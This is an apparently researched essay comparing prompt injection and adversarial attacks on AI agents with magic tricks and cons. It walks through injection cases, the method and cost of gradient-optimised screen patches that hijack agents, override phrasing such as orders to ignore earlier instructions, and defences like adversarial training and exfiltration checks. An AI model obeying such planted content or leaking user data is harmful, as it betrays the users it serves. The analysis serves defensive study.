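Later reports describe attempts at theft. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that Forcepoint found ten injections with aims that included financial fraud, destroying data and stealing the keys programs use to access online services. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *OpenClaw AI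 agent tricked into phishing attacks, with user data compromised* (Fadilpašić, 2026) covers a report that found AI agents to be as naive as people.

Some attacks on agents exploit the software around the model instead of deceiving the model. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model act for the user. The extension waited for a click before running any of nine built-in tasks, but it didn't check that the click was real. Another extension could forge one and make Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar. A model better at spotting deception would probably have done the same thing, because the flaw was outside the model.

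| Case | Reported | Kind of attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image patches against agents | March 2025 | Optimised perturbation | Hijacked agents in the laboratory |
| ShadowLeak email | September 2025 | Persuasive content, also hidden | Researchers extracted Gmail data |
| Scam advert aimed at AI reviewers | December 2025 | Hidden instructions, partly persuasive | No confirmed success |
| Forcepoint's ten injections | April 2026 | Hidden instructions | Found on real websites |
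| Phishing of an OpenClaw agent | June 2026 | Persuasive content | User data compromised |
| Sites seeking cryptocurrency payments | July 2026 | Hidden instructions | Found on real websites |
| Forged click in Claude for Chrome | July 2026 | Ordinary software flaw | Researchers showed it could expose private data |

Seven cases are too few to show how often each kind of attack occurs, especially since researchers produced at least three of them to demonstrate a weakness. The only perturbation in the table comes from a laboratory.

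### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Incident records already lacked perturbation attacks before AI agents were widely used. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued that attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems, and that security teams have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial examples. Presenting the paper in 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues said they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no evidence of a real incident caused by an adversarial example.

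They also studied a phishing-website detector that a security company was using. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority of these were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers looked closely at a few of the others and found evasion techniques that had been known for decades.

This sample contains only pages that made the detector uncertain. Gradient attacks can make a model confidently wrong, as the panda picture did, so a page built that way might have passed unchecked and been left out of the sample. The presentation is more cautious than the paper's title. Its final answer on whether real attackers compute gradients is "We cannot prove it (yet)".

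Later work has added little evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point for systems that watch network traffic for intruders, but it cites Apruzzese's work and offers no new incident data. It also explains why gradient attacks are impractical there. Outsiders can't inspect the model, the system isn't designed to answer their queries, and the features of network traffic constrain one another, so an attacker can't change them freely.

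*Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* tested attacks on commercial image-recognition services. Earlier papers had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries and no access to the model's parameters. The attacks were less effective on the commercial services, and the researchers blame the difference on several common mistakes in the earlier work.

An attacker can also make a perturbation without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes, keeps the best and repeats. So even if no real attacker computes gradients, some may be using perturbations.

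### Image patches that hijack agents

*MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that perturbations could threaten agents. It describes an attack on agents that use screenshots to operate a computer. A program called a screen parser marks the buttons and other elements in each screenshot, and a vision-language model then writes commands for the computer to carry out. The attack hides a perturbation in part of the screen, such as a desktop background or a picture on social media, and makes the model write the attacker's commands.

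The researchers used projected gradient descent to adjust the pixels in a patch covering about a seventh of the screen until the model gave every token of a short malicious program a probability above 99%. One program filled the computer's memory and the other opened a pornographic website. Agents usually shrink a screenshot before passing it to the model, so the researchers had to approximate the resizing in their calculation.

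An attack counted as successful only if the model reproduced the program exactly. The table gives results at the most random output setting reported. Attacks usually succeeded more often when the model always chose its most likely next token.

| Patch optimised for | Steps needed | Tested on | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request and one screen | 600 to 3,000 | The same request and screen | 100% |
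| | | New requests, same screen | 31–66% |
| | | Same request, new screens | 0% |
| 12 requests and 12 screens | 20,000 to 28,000 | New requests and screens | 75–90% |
| | | New requests, screens and screen parser | 24–71% |
| The same, on three models | About 74,000 | The three models | Over 90% |
| | | A fourth model | Failed to transfer effectively |

A patch made for a single screen is nearly useless, since moving a few icons can defeat it. Patches made for many screens are much more worrying, because they worked on requests and layouts the researchers had not used to build them. They often worked even when the agent came across them several steps into a task.

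The failure on the fourth model limits the threat. All four models belong to the Llama 3.2 Vision family, and the fourth was one of the attacked models before it was trained to follow instructions. If a patch can't transfer between two such similar models, a model update might break it too. Schaeffer and colleagues had found similar limits for image jailbreaks.

Aichberger and colleagues reply that an attack doesn't need a high success rate. If hundreds of millions of people used such agents, a rate of one in a million could still compromise hundreds of computers. A hijacked agent might also share the picture, spreading the attack to other agents. This is a fair reason to take patches seriously, but it applies equally to persuasive text, which an attacker can also post widely and can write without knowing the model's parameters.

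They also argue that text attacks are easier to filter out than subtle changes to pixels. That is probably true of well-known phrases, but OpenAI reports that filters usually miss fully developed persuasive attacks.

### What each attack costs

Apruzzese and his co-authors expect a real attacker to choose the strategy that achieves the goal with the least effort. Researchers usually measure effort by the number of queries, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. But the third-placed team was the first to submit its solution, and the winners were the last. Both teams relied only on their expertise, so the winners may have saved queries by spending more time thinking.

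Academic papers rarely count the effort an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none included human labour.

| | Blunt hidden order | ShadowLeak | Image patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to parameters | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Trials | None, if copied | A long period of trial and error | 600 to 74,000 optimisation steps |
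| Skill | Copying a known phrase | Writing a plausible request and knowing the agent's tools | Machine learning |
| What can stop it | Most models already ignore it | A fix by the developer | An unfamiliar model or, for simple patches, a different screen |

Blunt orders take so little effort that people keep using them despite their low success rate. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections. The orders also tend to stay in place. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then.

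Good persuasive attacks take more work than they seem to. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft* reports that Radware's researchers needed many attempts to make ShadowLeak work. They had to disguise the request, get the agent to use a particular tool and tell it to retry when it failed. With these tricks, the attack succeeded every time. Its success therefore came partly from technical knowledge of the agent, and persuasion alone might have worked much less often.

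According to ThaiCERT's *"ShadowLeak" Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025), OpenAI received a report of the attack on 18 June 2025 and fixed the problem about seven weeks later, in early August. Persuasive attacks can also fail when the software around a model changes, as the *INFUSE* tests showed. But an attacker can reword a failed email in minutes, whereas repairing an adversarial patch requires running the optimisation again with access to the new model.

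Computing power is probably a smaller obstacle to using patches than finding out which model the victim's agent uses, getting its parameters and making sure the agent sees the patch. Aichberger and his co-authors' evaluations took roughly 300 hours on a machine with eight A100 data-centre GPUs. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to about $4,800, which a serious criminal could afford.

Attacks that use text face a problem similar to resizing, because an attacker who doesn't know how an agent converts web pages can't be sure that hidden text will reach the model in a useful form. In Khodayari and colleagues' tests, the same injections worked 3.9% of the time when the model received the page as plain text and 1.1% of the time when it received the page's original code.

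### How attackers' choices could change

Some of these obstacles are already smaller for agents built on open-weight models. An attacker can download the model's parameters, use them to calculate gradients, and test as often as necessary without the victim's developer noticing. The patches in the laboratory worked on this kind of model.

Closed models are harder to attack, but Li and colleagues and later researchers have changed how such models describe a picture. Making a model write an exact program is more difficult, but an attacker might not need that much control if an agent makes purchases or approves documents based on how it interprets a picture.

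Automated search is also making persuasive attacks easier to produce. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, describes an AI attacker that OpenAI trained through reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. The attacker tests an injection in a simulation, revises it based on how the target agent would respond, and tries again. OpenAI said that the attacker could steer an agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies missing from both human testing and outside reports. *AgentPhishing* used a similar cycle to improve its emails.

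Such attacks are produced by optimisation, like the perturbation in the panda picture, but they work through meaning, like an ordinary scam. They require only the target's responses, not its gradients. For most criminals, they seem more worthwhile than perturbing pixels, at least while adversarial patches fail on models they weren't optimised against.

Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers are using AI to automate their work. Incident reports may then become harder to classify, since an investigator who finds a plausible email may be unable to tell whether a person wrote it or a program produced it after thousands of attempts.

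## Do the same defences work against both?

Developers can train a language model on deceptive emails much as they train an image classifier on perturbed pictures. But the mathematical guarantees that exist for small changes to a picture don't extend to the meaning of an email. The one defence that covers both kinds of attack is to limit what an agent can do after someone has deceived it.

### Training on attacks

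Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the loss small on the training pictures as they are. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep it small even after an attack. Mądry and his co-authors wrote the goal as

minimise over θ the average of [max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y)].

The part in brackets is the attacker's problem of finding the most harmful change within the limit. In practice, for each batch of pictures, the developer attacks the pictures with projected gradient descent, then trains the network on the altered versions with their original labels. Each batch needs new attacks because the network keeps changing. With a ten-step attack, this takes 11 gradient calculations per batch, compared with one in ordinary training.

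If Ilyas and his co-authors are right about non-robust features, adversarial training works because a faint texture that an attacker can reverse no longer helps to lower the loss. But it mainly protects against the kind of change used in training. Gilmer and colleagues tested a digit classifier trained this way, and it failed when they altered only the background.

Nobody can calculate the most harmful possible email, so developers of language models train another model to search for harmful ones. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how it does this for the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacking model tests its injections in a simulation and receives a record of the agent's reasoning, which outside attackers don't get. In one attack found this way, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and an email in the inbox got the agent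 to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on such attacks, focusing on those that currently succeed. By December 2025 it had given all Atlas users a version trained this way.

With pictures, Mądry and his co-authors reached nearly the same loss from 100,000 starting points, which is some evidence that the search gets close to the worst case. A search through possible emails isn't limited to small changes, so it could miss a whole type of attack. KataGo had nine rounds of similar training and still lost to a new attacker. OpenAI acknowledges that firm guarantees are hard to give and expects that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, will probably never be completely solved.

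### A guaranteed radius

Adversarial training doesn't prove that a picture classifier is robust either, since one that withstands every known attack may fail against a better one. Randomised smoothing, which does provide a proof, makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, runs an ordinary classifier on them, and answers with the most common label.

The noise added to each pixel value comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let p₁ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p₂ the probability that it gets the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no perturbation smaller than R can change the answer, where

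R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)].

The size of a perturbation here is the square root of the summed squared changes. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. If σ is 0.5 and the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, then

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The proof works because the noisy copies form a cloud around the picture, and a small change to the picture moves that cloud only slightly. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the share of copies with each label can't change much. In the worst case, moving the cloud by a distance d lowers the top label's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − d/σ) and raises the runner-up's to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₂) + d/σ). At a distance of 0.64, d/σ is 1.28 and both shares are 50%. At any shorter distance, the top label still has the larger share. This guarantee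 doesn't depend on how the classifier works or how the attacker found the perturbation, so it also covers attacks not yet invented.

A radius of 0.64 is small, though. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker changes all of them equally, the guarantee covers changes of about 3 steps out of 255 in a 32 by 32 colour picture. In a 224 by 224 picture it covers less than half a step, which is too small for an ordinary image file to record, and it would not have covered the panda perturbation.

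More noise increases σ but makes the pictures harder to recognise, which lowers p₁. The noise is already heavy when σ is 0.5. The developer also has to estimate p₁ from a sample. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label at this σ, the developer can be 99.9% confident that p₁ is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23. If 100,000 copies all do, the radius is still only 1.9.

### Why a reworded email has no radius

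A guaranteed radius is useful only if every input inside it should get the same answer. The panda image meets this condition because it still shows a panda after a tiny change to each pixel. But a small change to an email that asks an assistant to send someone a staff list can change what the assistant should do.

One could measure the distance between two emails by counting the words that differ, and perhaps prove that changing up to five words never alters what the assistant does. But deleting the word "not" can reverse a request, so the assistant should sometimes act differently after a single edit. An attacker can also rewrite every sentence and still ask for the same list. A radius wide enough to cover the rewritten email would also cover many emails that should get a different response.

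Measuring distance by meaning instead of words wouldn't solve the problem. The same email can be an honest request from the personnel department or a fraud from a stranger. The assistant should comply in the first case and refuse in the second, but the distance between the two texts is zero, so no rule based only on the text can be right both times. A guarantee could still be useful against a short string of gibberish added to a request, because the harm doesn't come from what the words mean.

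### What does knowing the secret do for people?

Spectators of a good French drop have a similar problem, because the real and false passes look nearly alike. Learning the method gives them a reason for doubt but doesn't make the passes easier to tell apart. A spectator who knows the trick and thinks both passes are equally likely no longer has a false belief, but can only guess where the coin is. The students who watched the expert in Phillips and colleagues' experiment were close to this position.

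Plikat and colleagues investigated what an explanation does change. Their participants watched 18 tricks with balls, cards and pencils, along with matching actions without a trick and other actions that were merely unusual. A letter at the start of each video told them whether to expect magic. Halfway through the videos for each kind of object, they watched explanations of the tricks as often as they liked and confirmed that they understood. Then they watched the same tricks again.

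On a scale from 1 to 5, the average surprise rating for the tricks fell from above 3 before the explanations to below 2.5 afterwards. Some of this drop probably came from repetition, since ratings also fell for the videos without tricks. But the gap between the tricks and the matching actions also narrowed, from about 4.1 standard deviations to about 1.6, so the explanations removed much of the surprise but not all.

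The participants moved their eyes along much the same path before and after the explanations, so they don't seem to have started watching where the secret action happened. But their brain activity did change. A computer program could identify from activity in visual areas, better than chance, whether an object had appeared, vanished or changed colour, and it was less accurate after the explanations. Plikat and colleagues interpret this drop as a weaker surprise signal.

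Someone who knows where the ball went may still be surprised to see it vanish, so surprise doesn't show that a person was fooled. The researchers had also asked participants to enjoy the videos without trying to work out the tricks. Tricks based on amodal completion are better evidence that illusions can persist after the method is revealed, because some of them still fool people who know how they work.

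Knowing a method can also make people too suspicious, as when experienced magicians doubted a real coin transfer. Recognising the method seems to help language models, which complied less when they noted in their reasoning that they were being persuaded. But this is little use against a request that looks completely normal.

### Why filters miss plausible emails

A common recommendation is to put a filter, sometimes called an AI firewall, between an agent and the outside world to screen incoming content for attacks. OpenAI says such filters usually miss fully developed attacks because detecting one is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

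An order to ignore all earlier instructions is fairly easy to catch because honest emails seldom contain one. The restructuring email in OpenAI's example is much harder to catch. To identify it as false, a filter would need evidence that the meeting it mentions never took place, or that the company has no such compliance system. The recipient probably knows both facts, but neither is in the text.

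False alarms are a problem too. Khodayari and colleagues found an injection at about one in 124,000 web addresses. Even a filter that caught every injection would produce about 124 false alarms for each one if it wrongly flagged one honest page in 1,000. People whom attackers often target would see fewer false alarms per injection, but most users would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

A filter for perturbed pictures looks for statistical traces of the change, so it doesn't have to judge whether a story is true. An attacker can also evade this filter. With access to its parameters, the attacker can adjust the pixels to fool both the filter and the model.

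### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will lie, for instance by claiming that an earlier refund never arrived. A sensible company uses software to limit how much the worker can refund, so that it doesn't depend on the worker to catch every lie.

OpenAI applies this idea through source-and-sink analysis. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, such as an email the agent will read. A sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. An attack needs both. An email assistant can't do its job without reading email, so protecting the sink is often more practical.

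The main example is Safe Url, a check designed to detect when an agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. Opening a web address can leak information, because an attacker can have the agent write a name or password into the address, which whoever runs the site then receives. When Safe Url detects a possible leak, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way to do the task. The same check covers page visits and bookmarks in Atlas, and searches and page visits in Deep Research.

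A check like this can work whether the agent was fooled by a persuasive email, a hidden paragraph or a perturbed picture, because it examines what the agent is about to send, not why. But it doesn't help when the agent causes harm without sending anything out, as in Forcepoint's travel example, where the assistant recommends a fraudulent booking company to its own user. Asking for confirmation also depends on the user noticing that something is wrong, and a request that seemed reasonable to the agent may seem reasonable to the user too.

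Users can reduce the number of sources and sinks themselves. OpenAI advises them to keep the Atlas agent logged out of their accounts when a task doesn't require access, and to give it specific tasks instead of telling it to read their email and do whatever is needed.

Another approach is to give the model rules about when to stop and ask. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tested such a confirmation policy on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. These figures give the share of cases with each unintended outcome:

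| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of those tested | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leak of private data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy made a large difference to GPT-5.6 Sol but little to Astra, which made far fewer mistakes to begin with. It didn't reduce Astra's data leaks. The tests were built to provoke mistakes and didn't focus on attackers, so they are only indirect evidence about prompt injection. When a model applies the rules itself, an attacker may also convince it that the user has already approved the action. A limit enforced by separate software avoids this weakness.

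### How resistant are current models?

Developers now publish figures for prompt injection, but their tests differ too much to rank the companies. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, an automated attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the August 2026 results for GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports the October figure for GPT-6 Sol, and the Astra system card gives Astra's September results. The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* discusses the results for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released the same month.

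| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% |
| | The same, within 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| | The same, within 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's automated attacks | 3.77% |
| | Gray Swan's collection, within 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's automated attacks | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacks | 0.21% |
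| | Gray Swan's collection, within 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Browser | 2.64% |
| | Browser, with a safeguard called auto mode | 0% |

A fixed test uses attacks written in advance, while in an adaptive test the attacker responds to what the model does. The collection from the security company Gray Swan is fixed. Its 1,810 attacks come from competitions held in early 2026, before Astra's release, so an attacker who could adjust them to Astra would probably do better. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes Anthropic's coding and computer-use tests for Fable 5.1 as adaptive, and calls the computer-use results "fantastic" and the coding results less impressive.

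OpenAI's own test is harder to classify. GPT-Red learned to attack by trial and error, but OpenAI doesn't specify whether GPT-Red adapted to Astra during the test. OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra, so the test may resemble the training. For its fixed jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker kept out of training, but it describes no such precaution for prompt injection. OpenAI's attacks succeeded 18 times less often against Astra than against GPT-5.6 Sol, while Gray Swan's succeeded only about three times less often. The smaller improvement is still real, and it is probably the better guide to how Astra would do against unfamiliar attackers.

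The number of attempts matters as much as the rate. If every attempt had an independent 3.77% chance, an attacker would need 18 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.21%, the attacker would need 330. Real attempts aren't independent, though. At the 17.8% per-attempt rate for Opus 4.6, 200 independent attempts would almost certainly include a success, but more than a fifth of the attacks still failed.

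### Are more capable models harder to fool?

OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a person does. Resistance has generally improved with each generation, but developers have also been training directly against prompt injection, so capability may not be the cause. Within the GPT-5.6 family, the most capable model, Sol, did slightly worse than the others on OpenAI's indirect tests. TechRepublic reports that attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the smallest model. In the GPT-6 family, the more capable of the two models in the table, Astra, was far more resistant than Sol.

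Results also vary within a single model. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark but was broadly comparable to earlier models against malicious attacks on agents in general. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them calls it the company's most robust model so far on an external prompt-injection benchmark. But it is somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify, which is the kind of claim the ShadowLeak email relied on.

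Observers disagree about how close prompt injection is to being solved. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes it as "approaching solved" and says users can assume in practice that their agents are safe, but warns that this could change at any time. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor is a security company with an interest in finding weaknesses, but the attacks it reports are still evidence of them.

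An attack may reach a different model from the one the user chose. When Fable 5.1's safety classifiers block a request, an older model takes over, often Claude Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks in the coding test, and 21 of the 29 in the browser test, were against a fallback model. The commentary suggests that Anthropic let users choose to have the task fail instead, or hand it to the more robust Opus 5.

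## What does the comparison with magic get wrong?

A magic show differs from an attack on an AI system in what the deceiver wants, what the target has agreed to, how many attempts the deceiver gets, and how the target works. Each difference can mislead people who rely on the comparison, though its defenders can answer some of these objections.

### Aim

Magicians want their audience to notice something. *Music as Misdirection* (2023) describes a magician as promising the illusion of an impossible event and implicitly inviting spectators to work out the method. The trick succeeds only if they can't think of a plausible explanation. According to a summary on the blog Aesthetics for Birds, the philosopher Jason Leddington argues that fooling people isn't the main goal of theatrical magic, which presents events as really happening even though spectators know they are impossible.

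A magician wants the audience to see the effect of a trick but not the method, while an attacker usually wants the user to notice neither. For example, if a planted email gets an assistant to send out an employee's address, the attacker hopes the user will see only a summary of the day's messages.

A successful attack therefore need not look strange. When the magician opens an empty fist, spectators get strong evidence that they misjudged where the coin went, but a leaked address provides no such evidence. For the same reason, research on the surprise that tricks cause is of little use for understanding attacks.

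A defender of the comparison can answer that only the part before the reveal matters. *Extended Goal Recognition*, which draws lessons from magic, describes how a magician lowers suspicion with a ruse, such as taking one object out of a pocket to hide putting another in. The restructuring email also gave an innocent reason for a harmful action. *A psychologically-based taxonomy of misdirection* adds that one of the most powerful techniques is to do the secret work before the trick seems to have started. Forcepoint's travel page similarly plants a false fact a month before it matters. This is a fair answer, but it compares attacks only with a magician's methods and leaves out the experience of the impossible.

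### Consent

Spectators know they are watching a trick and accept limits on what they can check, so they don't grab the magician's hand. Zaghi-Lara and colleagues write that a trick should happen once, at the magician's pace, and that a good spectator enjoys the impossible instead of resisting it. These limits need not apply to an AI agent. Its developer can let it look up a message's sender or consult a second source before acting, so a method that fools an audience might fail against it.

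But consent also makes the magician's job harder, because people who come to see a trick expect to be deceived. Most people reading their email don't, so the skill of magicians doesn't show that only skilled attackers are dangerous. Developers now train agents to expect deception, which makes them somewhat more like a magic audience, although some of these agents also reject honest emails.

### Do confidence tricks fit better?

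Cons resemble attacks on AI systems more closely than magic tricks do in their aim and in the victim's lack of consent. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* describes the "big store" cons of the Depression, in which teams of swindlers set up fake businesses to draw in victims. It also describes a man who telephoned fast-food restaurants in the 1990s and 2000s, posed as a police officer, and over a long call convinced managers to strip-search their employees. Unlike a magician's audience, these victims had not agreed to a performance, and the deception depended on their not recognising it as one.

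The comparison is weaker in other respects. Many con artists build trust over a series of meetings, while ShadowLeak needed only one email. The scams in *SEA* are closer because they unfolded over long conversations. A con artist also usually deceives the person who will lose the money, whereas a prompt injection deceives an agent that works for the victim. The restaurant managers are a better parallel, since the caller got them to misuse their employer's authority.

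Security researchers call this the "confused deputy" problem, in which an outsider tricks a program into using its special privileges on the outsider's behalf. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. This comparison describes who harms whom better than magic or a con does, but it doesn't explain what makes a message convincing.

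### One performance or thousands of attempts

Magicians have a rule against repeating a trick because, as *Never Repeat the Same Trick Twice* points out, a second showing gives spectators more time to work out the method. The rule depends on spectators remembering the first showing.

A model normally starts every new conversation from the same parameters, with no trace of the last one, unless its developer has added a memory. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) relied on this in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, where they asked models the same question 100 times in separate chats. An attacker can repeat a deceptive message in the same way.

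Even if only one message in 1,000 fools a model, an attacker who tries 3,000 different ones has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. The attacker can then send that message to other people who use the same model, though it may not work every time. Someone who pictures an attack as a single magic performance will take a low success rate per attempt as a sign of safety. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) cites evidence from 2025 that human attackers who kept adapting routinely reached 100% success against models with nearly perfect scores on safety benchmarks.

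Magicians experiment too, but they can't try 3,000 versions of a trick in an afternoon, and no two audiences are the same. Zaghi-Lara and her co-authors credit the art to centuries of trial and error, and each new audience gives a magician another chance to test a trick.

Identical copies also help the developer. One update, like OpenAI's to Atlas, can protect every user, whereas exposing a magician's secret protects only the people who hear about it. Repeated attempts may also reveal the attacker. David C recommends watching for failed requests to an agent's tools, because attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it works. This won't catch an attacker who refines the attack on a downloaded model.

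### Attention

Many tricks depend on controlling when and where people look. The magician Slydini leaned forward to raise his audience's attention and leaned back to relax it. Spectators are also less likely to notice a secret action just after a joke or the climax of a routine. *On the cognitive bases of illusionism* explains that magicians never fully reveal an effect in advance, so that spectators don't know where to focus.

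None of this has a direct counterpart in a language model, which processes all the text it receives. A joke in one sentence won't make it miss the next. (Engineers call one of its mechanisms "attention", but this calculates how much each token should influence the processing of the others.) The video network differed from people in a similar way, since it followed coins they had lost track of. But examining everything doesn't make a system hard to deceive, and the same network placed a hidden coin in the wrong hand.

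The closest thing to distraction in a language model may be the effect of length. Ye and his co-authors found that the further a piece of text was from the start of the input, the less the model's internal activity marked it as part of the developer's instructions. This might explain why such instructions lose force as they get longer, which seems more like dilution than like a magician drawing the audience's attention elsewhere.

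A better defense of the comparison is that people supervise many agents. A user who has approved twenty harmless requests may approve the twenty-first without checking it, and the magician's knowledge of attention applies directly to that lapse.

### Instructions and data

The biggest difference is that a language model does not separate instructions from data. David C explains this through SQL injection, an older attack on websites. A site combines its own database commands with text that a visitor types, so an attacker can type something that the database will run as a command. Programmers can prevent this by marking the visitor's text as data, which the database then never executes. A language model instead predicts the next token from all the text so far, whether that text came from its developer, its user or a stranger's web page. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never have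 a complete fix.

Developers label text by source and train models to treat a web page as information, not as orders. To test whether these labels work, Ye and colleagues labelled identical copies of ordinary passages as coming from different sources, then trained a simple classifier to identify the labelled source from the model's internal activity. Since only the labels differed, the classifier could learn only the labels' effect on the model.

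They then gave four open models text that sounded like a user but was labeled as a tool's output, as a command planted on a web page would be. The classifier still assigned an average probability of 76 to 88% that the text was the user's. In a further 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the planted request registered least like a user's and 70% when it registered most like one.

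So these models seem to judge who is speaking mainly by how the text sounds. People can make that mistake too, which is how the false police officer succeeded. But a restaurant worker can tell that a demand for the money in the cash drawer came from the customer at the window, however official it sounds. Ye and his co-authors also found that models could mistake outside text for their own reasoning if it was written in the same style, whereas a con artist can't pass off his words as the victim's own thoughts.

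The researchers conclude that models which resist prompt injection have memorised known attacks and still don't perceive sources correctly. That would explain why adaptive attacks succeed so much more often than the fixed attacks used in tests. However, the researchers examined the internal activity only of open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so their conclusion is less certain for the leading closed models, which have become much harder to attack.

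### Is it misleading to call prompt injection a scam?

OpenAI predicted that prompt injection, like online scams, would probably never be fully solved. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* called this comparison misleading. It argued that scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention, trust and time pressure, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in how language models are built. People can learn to recognise scams, but OpenAI has to find a technical fix for its models. The Decoder also objected that the comparison shifts responsibility to users, or at least suggests that it is acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do.

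In its March 2026 post on designing agents, OpenAI in effect answers The Decoder without mentioning it. The company uses the comparison to decide how to limit the damage from a successful deception, and it advises developers to ask what controls a human employee would need in the same situation. This advice doesn't depend on people and models failing for the same reason. David C, who puts even more weight on the technical flaw, passes on a similar suggestion that a model reading text from an outside party should have only the privileges one would give that party.

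The reply is convincing about design, and it largely answers the complaint about responsibility, since these controls are the developer's job. But it doesn't justify OpenAI's pessimism, because the persistence of scams isn't evidence that a software flaw can't be fixed. David C gives a better reason for pessimism, which is that models have no built-in boundary between instructions and data. Schneier on Security leaves open how much of the problem is inherent to language models and how much comes from how developers train them.

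The Decoder's distinction is also incomplete. A model that perfectly separated instructions from data would ignore an order hidden in a web page, but it could still accept the page's false claim about which company handles emergency bookings, or misjudge whether an email came from a colleague. These are failures to detect a lie, so the comparison with scams seems right here.

### Does a model feel obliged?

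Meincke and colleagues, whose persuasion techniques made models more willing to help with drug synthesis, call the models' behaviour "parahuman" and the weakness "sociological, not technical". They don't claim that models have feelings. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) objects to this kind of vocabulary. It argues that even "sycophancy", the usual term for a model's tendency to agree with its user, is the wrong word, because a sycophant flatters people to gain an advantage and a model has no interests to advance.

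The two explanations lead to different predictions. If a model complies because something in it works like a sense of obligation, removing the person to whom it might feel obliged should remove most of the effect. If it is continuing a pattern in text, the text alone may be enough to produce the effect.

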